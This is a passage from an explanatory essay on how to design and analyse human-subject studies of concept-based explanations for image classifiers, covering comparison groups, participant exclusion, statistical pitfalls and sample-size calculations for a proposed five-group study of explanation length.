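the same as for HU-MCD. In a forward test, a participant would correctly predict "bedroom". But if the question is what the model will answer once someone removes the bed, the participant may well say "kitchen", because the explanation hides the fact that "living room" was a close second.

Matching every class is a demanding standard. Most of these methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so their scores for other classes are poor. Some users only want to know why the model gave the answer it did. Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark also had no human participants. CRAFT did badly in it, but helped people most with huskies and wolves, where they had only two classes to tell apart.

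Researchers can distinguish a bad explanation from a misread one by adding an ideal reader, a program that receives the correct concept labels and applies the explanation exactly. If the program correctly predicts the model's output on 70% of the test items and people manage 65%, most of the errors come from the explanation. If the program reaches 95% and people manage 65%, people are having trouble using the explanation.

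### Items, comparison groups and workload

The checklist study used only photos on which the explanation agreed with the model, so an ideal reader would have scored 100%. This works for studying how people read correct explanations, but researchers also need a random sample of photos to find out how well people would predict the model in practice.

Many studies can't show whether an explanation helped. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they reviewed had no comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful. A study can add a placebo group to its label-only and example groups to test whether people respond to the content of an explanation or just to having one.

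*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) had such a control. It compared 29 people without explanations, 32 with placebo explanations and 35 with actionable explanations. The groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the AI (p = .851) or in how they rated its explanations (p = .213). This is a reason to be wary of relying on ratings. But with groups of this size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more between placebo and actionable explanations, so this one could easily have missed a moderate difference.

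The effect of length is also hard to isolate, because longer lists tend to differ from shorter ones in workload, faithfulness and the kinds of concepts they contain.

### Who takes part and who drops out

Studies often recruit crowdworkers and students instead of the doctors or auditors who would use the explanations. These participants are suitable for testing whether people can find a windowpane in a photo, but their results can't show whether an auditor would notice a suspicious concept or spend ten minutes checking it.

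AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a study in which stand-ins for conference organisers matched papers to reviewers. Highlighted text made them more confident but didn't improve their decisions. The same researchers worked with fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their regular work to participate. Such studies are hard to organise, but they can show whether anybody acts on the explanation, which a crowdsourced test can't. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that explanations rarely influence real work.

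Excluding participants can undo random assignment. This can happen when far more people fail attention checks in one group than in another, as in the sparrow study, or when researchers leave out people who never used an interface control. Researchers should set the exclusion rules in advance, give every group the same attention checks before the groups' treatments differ, and report an analysis of everyone they assigned.

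### Mistakes in the statistics

**Counting answers instead of people.** If 100 people each make 12 predictions, the study has 1,200 predictions but less information than 1,200 people would provide, because some people are better at the task than others. The number of independent predictions with the same information is

1,200 / (1 + (12 − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If r is 0.2, this gives 375. A value near 0.2 fits the checklist groups with 8 and 16 concepts, provided that the published standard deviations describe differences between participants. An analysis that treats all 1,200 predictions as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of 1.8. Researchers can avoid this by analysing one average per person or by using a mixed-effects model, as Bogani and colleagues did.

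**Running many tests.** *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on model behaviour, reports 18 significance tests at the 5% level without a correction. If no real effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 60%.

The paper's tests overlap, so the true chance is different, and the paper describes the analysis as exploratory. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.28%. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which examines the concepts that networks rely on, applies this correction to each set of tests. It also repeats the analysis on five overlapping splits of the data and counts an effect only if all five p-values are below the threshold.

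**Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" is a mistake.** *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a software experiment without human participants, found a difference of exactly zero in one comparison of 114 pairs. It warns against treating the two versions as equivalent, because the comparison could reliably detect only differences of 17 points or more. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes a similar result as "no detectable difference at this N", and estimates that finding even a medium-sized difference would take about 52 people per group.

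To show that two explanations work about equally well, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If they choose 5 points, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −5 and +5. The accuracy results for 8 and 32 concepts are not nearly this precise.

**Choosing a sample size without a reason.** Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies and found that 194 did not justify their number of participants. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 did not report a power analysis, a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Even so, 150 of the 220 drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general. Papers with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples.

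### A better study of length

Suppose researchers want to know whether 32 concepts help people predict a scene classifier better than 8 do. Everyone first studies the same photos with the model's labels, then predicts its labels for new photos. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of five groups:

| Group | What participants see besides the labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Nothing | Shows what people can predict without an explanation |
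| Examples | More photos that the model gave each label | Shows whether concepts beat additional examples |
| 8 concepts | Eight concepts and their weights for each class | Short explanation |
| 32 concepts | The same eight and 24 more, with weights | Long explanation |
| Scrambled | The same eight with their weights swapped around | Shows whether people use the weights |

The concept lists and example photos stay on screen during the test, which doesn't reveal the answer. The screen shows no running total, so people have to combine the weights themselves. The researchers fit the weights separately for each list, so that the short explanation is as faithful as eight concepts allow, and report the ideal reader's score for both lists.

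Half of the test photos should be ones that the model labels differently from how most people would. Researchers can find these by asking a separate group to label photos without seeing the model's answers. If most people label a photo "shop" and the model labels it "bedroom", the photo qualifies. Choosing photos that the model gets wrong isn't enough, because people may make the same mistake. Someone who relies on common sense would score only about 50% on this test, so the study can show participants the real class names, which ordinary users would also see.

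This balance exaggerates the benefit for everyday use, so the researchers should also weight the results by how often each kind of photo occurs. Suppose everyone predicts 90% of the ordinary photos correctly, and concepts raise accuracy on the surprising ones from 30% to 60%. The test average rises from 60% to 75%. If only one photo in ten is surprising, everyday accuracy rises from

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%.

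Each person sees 12 photos from a pool of at least 100, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual pictures. Results for all photos show which list is more useful in practice, while results for just the photos where both lists lead to the model's answer show whether the longer list is harder to read.

**Workload.** Every group sees the same number of photos and gets the same pay, plus a bonus for accuracy. At the speeds from the checklist study, 12 photos would take about 3.5 minutes with 8 concepts and 9 minutes with 32. The extra time is a drawback of the longer list, so the researchers should report it instead of correcting for it. They can look for fatigue by comparing the first six photos with the last six. To find out whether the longer list still helps busy users, they could run two more groups with a limit of 20 seconds per photo.

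In a better study, the main measure is the share of each participant's predictions that match the model's output. Secondary measures are time, confidence and a separate test of whether participants notice the model's errors. Trust ratings are worth collecting only if the researchers also measure whether participants trust correct answers rather than wrong ones.

Scoring people's predictions by how wrong they are can reveal more than marking them right or wrong, because picking the model's second choice is a smaller mistake than picking its last. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) scored a new study of 86 people and earlier data from 124 this way, and found one significant result where right-or-wrong scoring would have found none. The gain is small, and researchers who choose the scoring method after seeing the data are running an extra test, which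 raises the chance of a false positive.

### How many people it needs

The number of people per group depends on how much participants vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect:

n = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. In the checklist study, the standard deviations for prediction accuracy ranged from 22 to 30 points, so 25 is a reasonable assumption. For a difference of 10 points,

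n = 2 × 25² × 7.84 / 10² = 98 people per group.

Halving the difference researchers want to detect quadruples the sample they need, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 392 people per group, compared with 98 for a 10-point difference. With 25 people per group, as in most of the checklist study's conditions, they can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points.

Showing each person more photos only slightly reduces the number of participants needed. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2 and average accuracy is 64%, doubling the photos from 12 to 24 lowers the standard deviation of people's scores only from about 25 points to 23. The number of people needed to detect a 10-point difference falls from 98 to about 84, but the 32-concept group would have to work for 18 minutes.

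The five-group study has three main comparisons: 8 concepts against 32, against the label alone, and against examples. Correcting for three tests raises the requirement from 98 to 131 people per group, or 655 in total. Ramaswamy and colleagues paid about $800 for 125 participants, or $6.40 each, so a study of this size would cost roughly $4,200 if participants took about as long. Detecting 5-point differences would require about 2,600 people and cost about $17,000.

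Showing that explanations with 8 and 32 concepts are equivalent to within 5 points would take about 430 people in each of those two groups, even if the true difference is zero.

Few researchers could recruit 98 radiologists per group, so with experts it makes more sense for each person to use both the short and the long list, on different photos and classes. If people's scores with the two lists correlate at 0.5, detecting a 10-point difference takes 49 people in total instead of 196. Half should start with the short list and half with the long one, because what they learn about the model from the first list may help them with the second.
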